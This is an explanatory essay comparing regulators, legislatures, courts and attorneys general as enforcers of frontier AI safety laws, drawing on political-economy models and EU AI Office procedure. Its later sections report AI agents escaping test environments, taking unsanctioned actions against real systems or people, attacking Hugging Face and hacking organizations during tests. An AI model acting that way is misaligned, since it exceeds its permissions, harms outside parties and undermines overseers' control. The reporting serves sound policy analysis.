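# Who should enforce AI safety duties: regulators, legislatures or courts

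## Safety duties on AI developers and the steps of enforcing them

Safety duties are legal obligations on AI developers to assess, reduce, disclose or report serious risks from their models. The leading companies first wrote such rules for themselves in voluntary safety policies. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made parts of that practice compulsory, and a bill before the US Congress would do the same nationally. The laws apply mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. US legislators set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put heavier duties on the largest firms.

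The duties are similar across jurisdictions, but how they are enforced differs widely. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case. In the EU, the European Commission investigates and sets the fine. The US bill would bring in private auditors.

Under the central duty in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company tests for and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the company choose its own risk thresholds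 and safeguards. A company can therefore make weak commitments that are easy to keep, although it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

### Five steps of enforcement

Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. Five things have to happen before the law has its full effect.

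Somebody must detect the breach. SB 53 creates no inspectors, so the state depends on what the company publishes, the reports it sends to the California Office of Emergency Services, and employees who come forward. The act protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer.

An official must then investigate and decide whether to bring a charge. Only the attorney general can do this for a skipped test. Private persons cannot sue over such a breach, though an employee can sue over retaliation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

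Next, someone has to decide whether the company broke the law. In California a court does this, and it would have to read the company's own framework closely, because a promise to test "where appropriate" is much harder to enforce than a promise to test every model. If the company loses, the punishment is a civil penalty (a fine that requires no criminal conviction) of up to $1 million, depending on how severe the violation was. SB 53 gives no one the power to order the company to run the missing test or withdraw the model. Finally, the company can appeal to a higher court.

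An institution may carry out nearly all of these steps or only one. The European Commission detects violations, brings charges, decides cases and imposes penalties, leaving only the review to judges. California splits the work among its Office of Emergency Services, its elected Attorney General and the courts. When one institution handles most of the steps, its staff can build up expertise and act quickly, but it also judges its own accusations. Dividing the steps guards against that but adds points at which a case can stall. For example, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents but cannot sue, and SB 53 allows but does not require it to pass those reports to other agencies.

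### Independence, accountability and capture

People who argue about enforcers usually argue about three properties, and the words need fixed meanings.

Independence is an enforcer's freedom from direction by politicians and the firms it oversees. A judge who rules against the governor who appointed her and keeps her post and salary is independent. Independence can be formal, meaning it is written into law, or actual, meaning it holds in practice. An agency head who has a fixed term but clears every large case with the president's staff has only formal independence.

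Democratic accountability is the ability of voters, directly or through the people they elect, to demand reasons from an enforcer and to replace it. Most US states elect their attorney general. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won new attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026, so voters in those states changed the party in charge of enforcement.

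A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery or any other lawbreaking. For example, an aviation agency is captured if it puts off a costly safety rule year after year because the airlines supply its data, train its experts and hire its senior staff.

These properties conflict. Any protection that keeps a president from making an official drop a case also makes it harder for voters to get her to bring one. A regulator that ministers cannot control may still lack independence from the industry, because it may rely on the firms for all its information.

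### The candidates

A regulator is a standing public agency with specialist staff. It can write detailed rules, ask for documents and follow the same companies for years. The EU has given this job to the European Commission's AI Office. Unlike legislatures and courts, a regulator routinely looks for breaches before anyone complains. It is also the most exposed of the three to capture, because it deals with the same few firms every week.

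The legislature writes the duties. Its members answer to voters more directly than regulators do, and they can call executives to testify, demand documents and change a law that has failed. They do not normally decide whether a particular company broke a rule.

Courts do decide that, and judges with secure tenure have the strongest protection from both politicians and industry. But courts wait for someone to bring them a case. They do not monitor AI laboratories, and a judge may see only one dispute about frontier AI in a career.

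Elected attorneys general fit none of these descriptions. They belong to the executive branch, but in most states the governor does not choose them and cannot dismiss them. They answer to voters, as legislators do, but they act through lawsuits, which judges decide. Unlike specialist regulators, their offices handle everything from consumer fraud to environmental damage. American legislators have nonetheless given them the leading role in enforcing frontier AI laws. By contrast, the President appoints and can remove the federal attorney general.

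### The laws compared

The table covers three state laws, the EU's rules for general-purpose models and the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It lists New York's penalties and division of work as Governor Kathy Hochul announced them when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025; final amendments followed in 2026. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says Illinois requires annual independent compliance audits beginning in 2028, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* treats those audits as the main difference from the California and New York laws. Articles 53, 55 and 101 of the AI Act set out the EU duties and fines.

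| Law | Main duties | Who performs each step | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Detect: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general, from reports. Charge: attorney general only. Decide and punish: state court. Review: appeal courts | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
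| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Detect: an office in the Department of Financial Services. Charge: attorney general. Decide and punish: state court. Review: appeal courts | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Transparency duties similar to those in California and New York; annual independent audit | Detect: independent auditors. Other steps: not confirmed | Not confirmed | Audits from 2028 |
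| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; for models with systemic risk, also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Detect, charge, decide and punish: European Commission, through its AI Office. Review: EU Court of Justice | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: August 2, 2025. Fines: August 2, 2026 |
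| FRONTIER Act (US bill, July 2026 text) | Publish a framework and follow it; yearly compliance audit; report incidents within 72 hours; for the largest firms, continuous assessment by a licensed private verifier | Detect: auditors, verifiers and the Commerce Department. Charge: federal attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in. Decide and punish: courts. Review: appeal courts | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order | Not law |

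The penalties differ more than their headline figures do. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the state counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million before passage, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. SB 53 also does not specify whether a three-month failure is one violation or many, so a judge would have to decide. Under the federal bill, each day counts as a separate violation, so the same failure could cost about $90 million. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum penalty of €300 million.

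The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would also change who may make the rules. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes this clause targets. State attorneys general could still sue, but under the federal rules.

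That plan became less certain when Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as still pending before House Energy and Commerce. If it does not become law before the outgoing Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain, with one party in control of Congress and the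 other of the White House. Until a federal law passes, the binding duties on developers in the United States come from the states. The federal government has largely favored voluntary safeguards, as Tam notes.

### Why the choice is harder for AI

Every field of safety law has to divide up the same five steps. Frontier AI adds difficulties that weigh on each candidate differently.

AI developers know far more about their models than the state does. A food inspector can buy a product and test it, but nobody outside the company can examine a model that it uses only internally, and such models may be its most capable. California requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their own risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. The summary is confidential, so neither journalists nor outside researchers can check it. The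 federal bill would go further by giving private verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems. That would narrow the gap in knowledge, but the verifier would depend on the developer that hires it.

The worst harms may also be rare and very large. Most enforcers learn from a steady flow of small cases, and courts develop standards by deciding one injury after another. A law with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage may produce no cases for years, and the first could be a disaster. A $1 million fine cannot make up for a $1 billion loss, so an enforcer has to act on warning signs. What firms must report affects how many of those signs it sees. In California, the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, is a reportable critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so an enforcer could learn of the theft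 only after people had been hurt. Legislators narrowed the definition to this before they passed SB 53. Under the federal bill, the theft alone would be reportable.

Governments buy from the AI industry and promote it as well as regulating it. California's SB 53 opens with a finding that the state leads the world in AI, and it provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. These roles overlap more closely in Washington. The FRONTIER Act would place the main regulator, a new Under Secretary for AI Security, inside the Commerce Department, which also decides on exports of American AI chips. The bill creates the post in a single definition, with no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong,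 faults the bill for doing little to set up the body that must carry it out.

The Commerce Department's record with the chip industry is in dispute. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. According to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarize, the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. None of this is proven, and it concerns chip exports rather than model safety.

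Moving the work to the Justice Department would not remove the conflict. An executive order of December 2025 directed the federal attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make the attorney general the main plaintiff against the companies those state laws cover.

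## When an official should answer to voters, and when not

Shielding an enforcer from politicians also weakens voters' control over her. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole model when that loss of control is worth accepting. They compare decisions made by referendum, by an official who must win re-election, and by an official whom voters cannot remove. They call the unremovable official a "judge", but most of their argument applies equally to appointed bureaucrats whose jobs do not depend on what they decide.

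### A model of two decisions

In each of the model's two periods, someone must choose between two actions. The right action is the one voters would prefer if they had all the facts. Voters lack the facts but still favor one action, which is right with probability p. This probability is close to 1 on questions they know well, but it can fall to one half, no better than a coin toss, on highly technical ones.

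The official knows which action is right, but voters do not know whether she shares their interests. With probability π she does, and she prefers the right action. Otherwise she prefers the wrong one, perhaps because she favors a particular industry.

Suppose a regulator has to decide in each of two periods whether a company may release a new AI model, and most voters want it released. The popular choice is right with probability p = 0.6, and the regulator's own view is right with probability π = 0.75. Each right decision scores 1, so a perfect record is 2. Voters deciding for themselves would make the popular choice both times and score 2p, or 1.2, on average. A regulator they cannot remove would follow her own view both times and score 2π, or 1.5, on average.

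An election changes her calculation. She values acting on her own view at G and holding office at R, and she discounts the second period by a factor β. If she prefers the unpopular action and takes it, she gains G now, but the voters replace her. If she takes the popular action instead, she gives up G now and keeps her post. In the second period she will then enjoy R and also follow her own view, because no further election awaits her. She abandons her own judgment in the first period if

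β(G + R) > G.

An official panders when she chooses an action because it is popular, whether or not it is right. In Maskin and Tirole's model, G is the value to her of acting on her own view, R is the value of holding office, and β is the weight she gives to the next term. She panders when δ, the ratio β(G + R)/G, is greater than 1. If β is 0.9, G is 10 and R is 5, a second term is worth 13.5 to her, which is more than the 10 she gets from following her own view now, so she panders. If she cares nothing for office itself, R is zero, a second term is worth only 9, and she follows her own view.

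An official who panders makes the voters' choice in the first period and her own in the second, so she scores p + π, or 1.35. That always lies between the scores for a referendum and an unremovable official, so an elected official who panders is never the best option. Voters also learn nothing about her, because good and bad officials behave alike in the first period.

An elected official who does not pander does a little better than one whom voters cannot remove. Her first decision is right with probability 0.75. Voters then keep her if she chose the popular action, which happens 55% of the time. Of the officials they keep, 82% share the voters' interests, compared with 75% of newcomers. The second decision is therefore right with probability 0.7875, and the expected number of right decisions is about 1.54 out of two.

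| Who decides | First decision right | Second decision right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, directly | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Elected official who panders | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Official whom voters cannot remove | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Elected official who does not pander | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.54 |

In this example, elections can do much more harm than good. Pandering causes a loss of 0.15 compared with having an official whom voters can't remove, while the chance to replace bad officials adds less than 0.04. The gain is small because voters can judge an official only against their own uncertain opinion. Two-thirds of the officials they dismiss for an unpopular choice share the voters' interests.

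Maskin and Tirole's result assumes that elected and unremovable officials are equally likely to share the public's interests, an assumption that fits AI poorly. If industry capture reduced a regulator's π below 0.675 while a politician's stayed at 0.75, even a pandering politician would score higher. It therefore makes sense to shield an enforcer from elections only if another safeguard protects her from capture.

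Secure tenure also concentrates risk. An official who does not share voters' interests and cannot be removed gets both decisions wrong, which happens a quarter of the time when π is 0.75. Two officials serving one term each would average the same 1.5 correct decisions, but both would be wrong only about 6% of the time. Maskin (2010), in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, a lecture on the same work, therefore concludes that voters who dislike risk should limit the scope of an unremovable official's power.

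### When voters can see the results

So far, voters have not known whether the first decision was right when they voted. Now let q be the probability that they find out before voting. An official tempted by a wrong action gains G if she takes it but loses her post with probability q. If δq is greater than 1, the risk of losing her post outweighs the gain, and even an official who does not share the public's interests makes the right choice. The first decision is then always right, and the total rises to 1 + π, or 1.75, higher than any score in the table.

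For the official described earlier, whose δ is 1.35, that requires q to be above 0.74. When q is lower, officials who share the public's interests follow their own view, while some of the others choose the right action because it is popular. Elections still help, and the score is at least 1.55. But if δ(1 − 2q) is greater than 1, which for this official means q is below about 0.13, everyone may go back to pandering.

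The case for shielding an official from voters is therefore strongest where results come slowly, and rare catastrophes are an extreme example. Suppose a regulator wrongly approves a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster before the next election. In 98 cases out of 100, voters see a useful product and no harm. If disasters are their only evidence, q is 0.02, and officials can still have reason to pander. A regulator who rightly blocks the same model may fare worse with voters, who notice the missing product but cannot see the disaster she prevented.

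An elected enforcer could be too lenient for years and then, after a serious accident, too harsh for a few months. Voters may want the state to shut down a model that had nothing to do with the accident, and an official who panders to them would do it.

A government can raise q, the chance that voters learn before the next election whether an official decided well, without waiting for a disaster. Maskin and Tirole point to bodies such as the US General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, which publish evaluations of officials' work but leave the decisions to others. They tentatively suggest that such evaluators should not face elections themselves, since an elected evaluator might pander too. Public audit results and reports of near misses could raise q for AI, but California's confidential risk summaries cannot, because voters don't see them.

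### Evidence from elected regulators

Some American states elect officials whom others appoint, which allows a rough test of these ideas. In 1960, fourteen states elected their public utility commissioners, and in 1997 eleven did. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, Besley (2002) explains that he and Stephen Coate compared electricity prices in 40 states that kept the same system throughout that period. After allowing for differences in costs, population and economic conditions, they found that households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less, at 1992 prices. Elected regulators were also less likely to let utilities pass changes in their costs on to customers.

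In *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, Besley and Coate (2003) attribute the difference between the two kinds of regulator to the way elections bundle issues. A governor who appoints a utility regulator also answers for schools, taxes and much else. Few people choose a governor based on electricity prices, so the governor loses little by favoring the utilities, which care intensely about regulation. A candidate for regulator runs on that one issue and gains by siding with consumers.

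That is a serious argument for electing regulators, and it doesn't assume that voters are experts. But states with elected regulators also had more power interruptions between 1984 and 1997, which Besley treats as suggestive evidence that low prices discouraged investment in the network. He also cites a study of 1979–1983 data in which utilities under elected regulators had lower bond ratings, a sign that lenders expected thinner margins. Households see the price of electricity on every bill, whereas neglected investment may show up years later as a blackout. Elected regulators apparently did well on what voters could see and less well on what they could not, and AI safety resembles the reliability of the network more than the price of power.

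The evidence that electing regulators causes the price difference is weaker than the evidence that the difference exists. A 1984 review of the early studies concluded that election probably made little difference to the average customer. Only six states changed systems between 1960 and 1997, so researchers mostly have to compare states that may differ in other ways. In *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies* (2006), Guerriero used data on electricity markets and accounted for the possibility that political conditions shape a state's choice of system. After that adjustment, the effect held for elected judges but not for elected regulators.

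The bundling argument also supports electing attorneys general less than it seems to. Their offices cover so many other subjects that a voter who dislikes an attorney general's record on AI cannot vote on that alone. This makes an attorney general more like Besley and Coate's governor than their elected utility commissioner. A company with a lot at stake in AI enforcement may therefore have more influence over the office than voters do.

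### Evidence from elected judges

Research on courts shows how elections can make a decision-maker harsh toward companies. Tabarrok and Helland noted in *Court Politics* (1999) that 23 states elected judges, 10 of them in partisan elections. An injured local resident can vote for the judge, but a company from another state cannot. Trial lawyers, who benefit from large awards, also supply much of the money for judges' campaigns. Richard Neely, a retired judge of West Virginia's highest court, wrote that giving out-of-state companies' money to local plaintiffs helped him keep his job.

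Two economists collected more than 7,000 personal injury cases and noted whether each corporate defendant was headquartered in the state. *Exporting Tort Awards* (*Regulation*, 2000) gives the average awards.

| Defendant | Partisan elections | Appointed or elected without party labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state company | $652,720 | $384,540 | $268,180 |
| In-state company | $276,320 | $207,957 | $68,363 |

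Out-of-state companies paid more than local ones everywhere, possibly because they tend to be larger and richer. But the gap was $199,817 wider where judges ran under party labels. The wider gap came mostly from a greater share of awards above $500,000 rather than a small increase in every case.

One possible explanation was that states with partisan elections had laws more generous to plaintiffs. The economists could separate the effect of elections from the effect of the law because, when citizens of different states sue each other in federal court, judges with life tenure apply the same state law that an elected state judge would. *The Effect of Electoral Institutions on Tort Awards* (2002) also drew on 75,000 awards and controlled for injuries, incomes and the selection of cases that reach trial. When local plaintiffs won against out-of-state companies, the average award was 42% higher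 in partisan states. Helland and Tabarrok attribute about two-thirds of that difference to bias against outsiders, and the rest to generally higher awards against businesses.

Awards differed little between states that appointed judges and states that elected them without party labels, which suggests that party contests and the money behind them matter more than voting itself. The figures also don't show what size of award is correct, since judges in states without partisan elections may have given injured people too little.

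The finding matters for AI because most of the leading American developers are based in California. Regulation lists New York and Illinois among the states that elect judges in partisan elections, and California among those that appoint them. A trial in New York under the RAISE Act could therefore put an out-of-state company before an elected judge. The danger is smaller than in an injury case because the act caps the penalty, while the awards that drove the difference had no common cap.

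Elections can also make a judge more independent of other politicians. Maskin and Tirole cite several studies that suggest elected judges are more independent than appointed ones. A plausible reason is that an elected judge does not owe her post to the governor or legislature whose actions she reviews. But she may be less independent of voters and donors.

### Which tasks suit which officials

Elections weaken an official's incentive to study a question when the right answer is expensive to find. In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official who cannot lose her post will pay for information as long as it costs less than (1 − p)G, where p is the chance that the popular choice is right and G is the value she places on choosing well. If p is 0.6, she will pay up to 40% of G. An elected official who shares the public's interests risks losing her job if the answer turns out to be unpopular. If she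 values keeping her job 90% as much as choosing well (δ = 0.9), she would not pander if information were free, but she will pay only up to 4% of G to get it. Maskin and Tirole therefore assign technical decisions to appointed officials.

"The Politician and the Judge" assigns the most important decisions to elected officials. An official cares more about acting on her own view when a choice could define her career. Suppose a second term is worth 13.5 to her and acting on her own view is normally worth 10, so she panders to voters. If such a choice raises the 10 to 20, she stops pandering, and voters can learn something about her from what she did. Whether to halt a leading AI model is both highly technical and very important, so this conclusion conflicts with the paper's other one, that technical decisions should go to unelected officials.

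Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini take a different view of appointed officials in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007). They assume that a senior bureaucrat wants to impress professional peers and future employers with her ability, while a politician needs only to look good enough to beat an average challenger. In their model, results depend on talent, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the results.

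When talent varies widely among the people who might hold the job, a good result is strong evidence of ability, so an appointed official works hard to produce one. The same variation makes a politician's re-election depend more on chance, so effort does less to secure it. Suppose the burden of effort is half its square, both officials face equal rewards, and the variance of luck is 1. When the variance of talent is 0.1, the appointed official's effort is 0.09 and the politician's is 0.38. When the variance of talent is 4, the figures are 0.80 and 0.18. Politicians therefore suit tasks that mainly need effort, and appointed officials suit tasks that many people would do badly. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon clearly belongs with appointed officials.

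In Alesina and Tabellini's model, elected and appointed officials both try less hard when luck hides the quality of their work, and the paper does not find that poor measurement favors either one. The appointed official has an advantage only if peers can judge technical work better than voters can, which is likely for AI. But many of the people best able to judge an AI regulator's work are employed by the companies she regulates, which may later hire her. She might impress them by being rigorous or by being easy to deal with, and the model leaves out the second possibility.

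The 2004 working-paper version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* adds that politicians do better when the public's preferences may change and policy has to change with them, and worse when a small but powerful group has a large stake in the outcome. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. The technology and public attitudes toward it are changing, which favors leaving the rules to elected lawmakers. But a few very rich companies have a great deal to lose from individual enforcement decisions, which favors keeping those decisions away from politicians.

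### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In the models, each decision has a right answer that an informed official can discover. Many safety decisions have no such answer because they depend on what people value and who should bear a risk. A scientist may be able to estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack, but she cannot determine from her training what chance society should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software, or why a law should count 50 casualties as catastrophic but not 40. On the democratic view, the people who live with the consequences have a better claim than experts to make these judgments.

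Maskin and Tirole's framework supports part of this objection. They class questions of basic values as familiar to voters, which means a high p. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, voters deciding for themselves score 1.8, above the 1.5 for an official they cannot remove.

A majority can still impose too much risk on other people, so Maskin and Tirole also consider actions that benefit most voters but may badly hurt a minority. Suppose an action brings a net benefit of 1 in nine cases out of ten and a net loss of 10 in the remaining case. Always following the majority then produces an average loss of 0.1 per decision. Where such losses are likely, an official with secure tenure does better. Maskin and Tirole see federal courts' protection of constitutional rights as an example.

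The usual reply to the democratic objection is that elected lawmakers should decide how much risk is acceptable, and appointed specialists should decide whether a particular company has exceeded it. Alesina and Tabellini describe a similar division in British monetary policy, where politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Voters can punish the government for a bad target, but they have no say over individual rate decisions. For AI, this division would let a legislature change the acceptable level of risk while keeping ministers out of individual cases.

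California has only partly done this, because SB 53 leaves the risk thresholds to the developers, which are neither elected nor independent of the industry. A legislature may also have reasons to avoid that decision. In a companion paper, Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians tend to delegate risky tasks so that an agency can take the blame when things go wrong. A statute that requires only "reasonable" safety leaves the value judgment to whoever applies it.

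Even a precise threshold would be harder to apply than an inflation target. Statisticians publish regular inflation figures using a settled method, so outsiders can check whether the Bank of England has met its target. Nobody has a comparable measure of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. If a law capped that chance at one in 10,000 a year, two competent experts could examine the same model and disagree about whether it passed. The enforcer would have to decide which estimate to trust and how much doubt to tolerate before acting, and both choices affect how much risk the public bears.

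## How a specialist regulator enforces: the EU's AI Office

Specialists appointed to judge whether a company has taken too much risk need an institution to work in. James Landis made the classic argument for a permanent agency in *The Administrative Process*, published in 1938. He had helped draft America's securities laws and chaired the commission that enforced them. Landis thought courts and legislatures were badly placed to supervise a modern industry. An agency can watch one industry all year round, and its staff can write rules, investigate breaches and decide cases.

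An agency that regulates frontier AI can act on a poor test result or a near miss, while a court can't hear an injury claim until someone has been hurt. The agency also oversees several companies at once. If one company finds that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) have escaped from a test environment, the agency can ask every other company whether the same thing has happened there.

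Landis grew less confident in agencies. In a 1960 report to President-elect John F. Kennedy, he complained of long delays and warned that daily contact with industry representatives drew agencies toward the industry's point of view.

For frontier AI, the European Union has come closest to the specialist regulator Landis described in 1938. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains, and it does so through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems, but the Office also covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission argued that centralizing this work would spare developers from dealing with many separate authorities.

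### One suspected breach, from alert to appeal

Suppose the company that skipped its biological weapons test to meet a launch date sells the model in the EU, and the model is advanced enough to count as a systemic risk.

The first warning might come from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Under Article 90 of the Act (European Commission edition), the panel can send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It needs a simple majority of members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means at least 31 votes. The Commission may investigate after an alert but does not have to.

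A business that has built a product on the model can also complain, under Article 89(2). A start-up selling an AI laboratory assistant, for example, might notice that the model answers questions about dangerous pathogens. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks for a reasoned complaint with enough information to assess the breach. The Commission promises confidentiality but doesn't accept anonymous complaints, which may deter a small firm whose product depends on the developer. The developer's own staff can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. The complaint tool for the general public covers AI systems that the Office supervises, but not the models underneath them.

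The Office can also act on its own initiative, usually starting with a request for information. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A skipped test would probably show up as a missing result in the company's documents, and the company could hide it only by misleading the Commission, which is a separate offense.

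Article 92 lets the Office test the model itself, either to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can use its own staff for the testing or appoint outside experts.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, access can include source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. Testers may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it, and they may receive every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would show what the testers are doing. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions and train the model to pass them.

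When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. The developer may object to an expert but does not choose or pay them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the company reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses either request can be fined. Many cases may end earlier, though. If the company offers safety commitments during talks with the Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

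A fine also requires a finding that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Article 101 caps the fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It also takes account of promises the company made under an EU code of practice.

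### What the developer can do in its defense

Because the Commission both investigates and decides, the developer's protection depends heavily on procedure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, with evidence in annexes. On request, the developer also receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. A small group of outside lawyers and experts can normally read the unredacted file under confidentiality terms. Nobody on the developer's side has a right to see the Commission's internal documents.

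Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that, for the earlier steps, developers have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety. These include the right to be given reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, to have at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures based on a preliminary finding.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day a continuing breach ends. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. If the company ran its missing test on October 1, 2026, the Commission would have until October 2031. A new information request in 2029 would extend that to 2034. The power to fine would expire in October 2036 at the latest, plus any time the case spent in court.

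The company can then appeal to the EU Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Expertise without power is more common

Few other governments have given a specialist body similar powers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) recorded individual provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in the EU and 19 other places that regulate AI but host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on its findings.

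The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research organization with considerable technical skill. Schwab and colleagues note that across ten evaluation runs it recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institute can publish results like these and warn ministers, but it cannot fine a company or recall a model because it isn't a regulator.

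The survey also found that four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Governments mostly gave the work to existing regulators of banks, consumer products or personal data, whose authority covers the businesses that use a model rather than the company that trained it. Prohibitions addressed the uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities. A rule about use gives an enforcer little to act on until someone misuses the system, which removes one of Landis's main reasons for having an agency.

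The AI Office has the opposite problem, with strong powers but a small staff. When the Commission organized the Office in May 2024, it planned for about 140 people in five units. Only one unit was for AI safety, and others promoted innovation, robotics and uses of AI for the public good. The Office is part of a Commission department and is funded from the Commission's budget, so it cannot decide on its own to hire more testers.

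However, the Office can draw on outside expertise from the Scientific Panel and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it has appointed as Lead Scientific Adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says his work will cover testing and evaluating models, but also "innovation and adoption". Even the Lead Scientific Adviser therefore serves both of the Office's purposes, regulating AI and encouraging its use.

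### The first four months

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The Financial Express reported that the Commission was already talking to both companies two days before its powers took effect.

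The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

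Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, notes that the Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The title could mislead recipients because, according to Mondaq, the Act's separate rules for AI systems let a company leave a "simple" request unanswered. Model developers must answer under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine if they fail to comply.

For several weeks the Commission did not name the recipients of the Office's information requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, then told a group of news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, October 9, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office acted because it thought the documents the two American companies had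 volunteered were inadequate.

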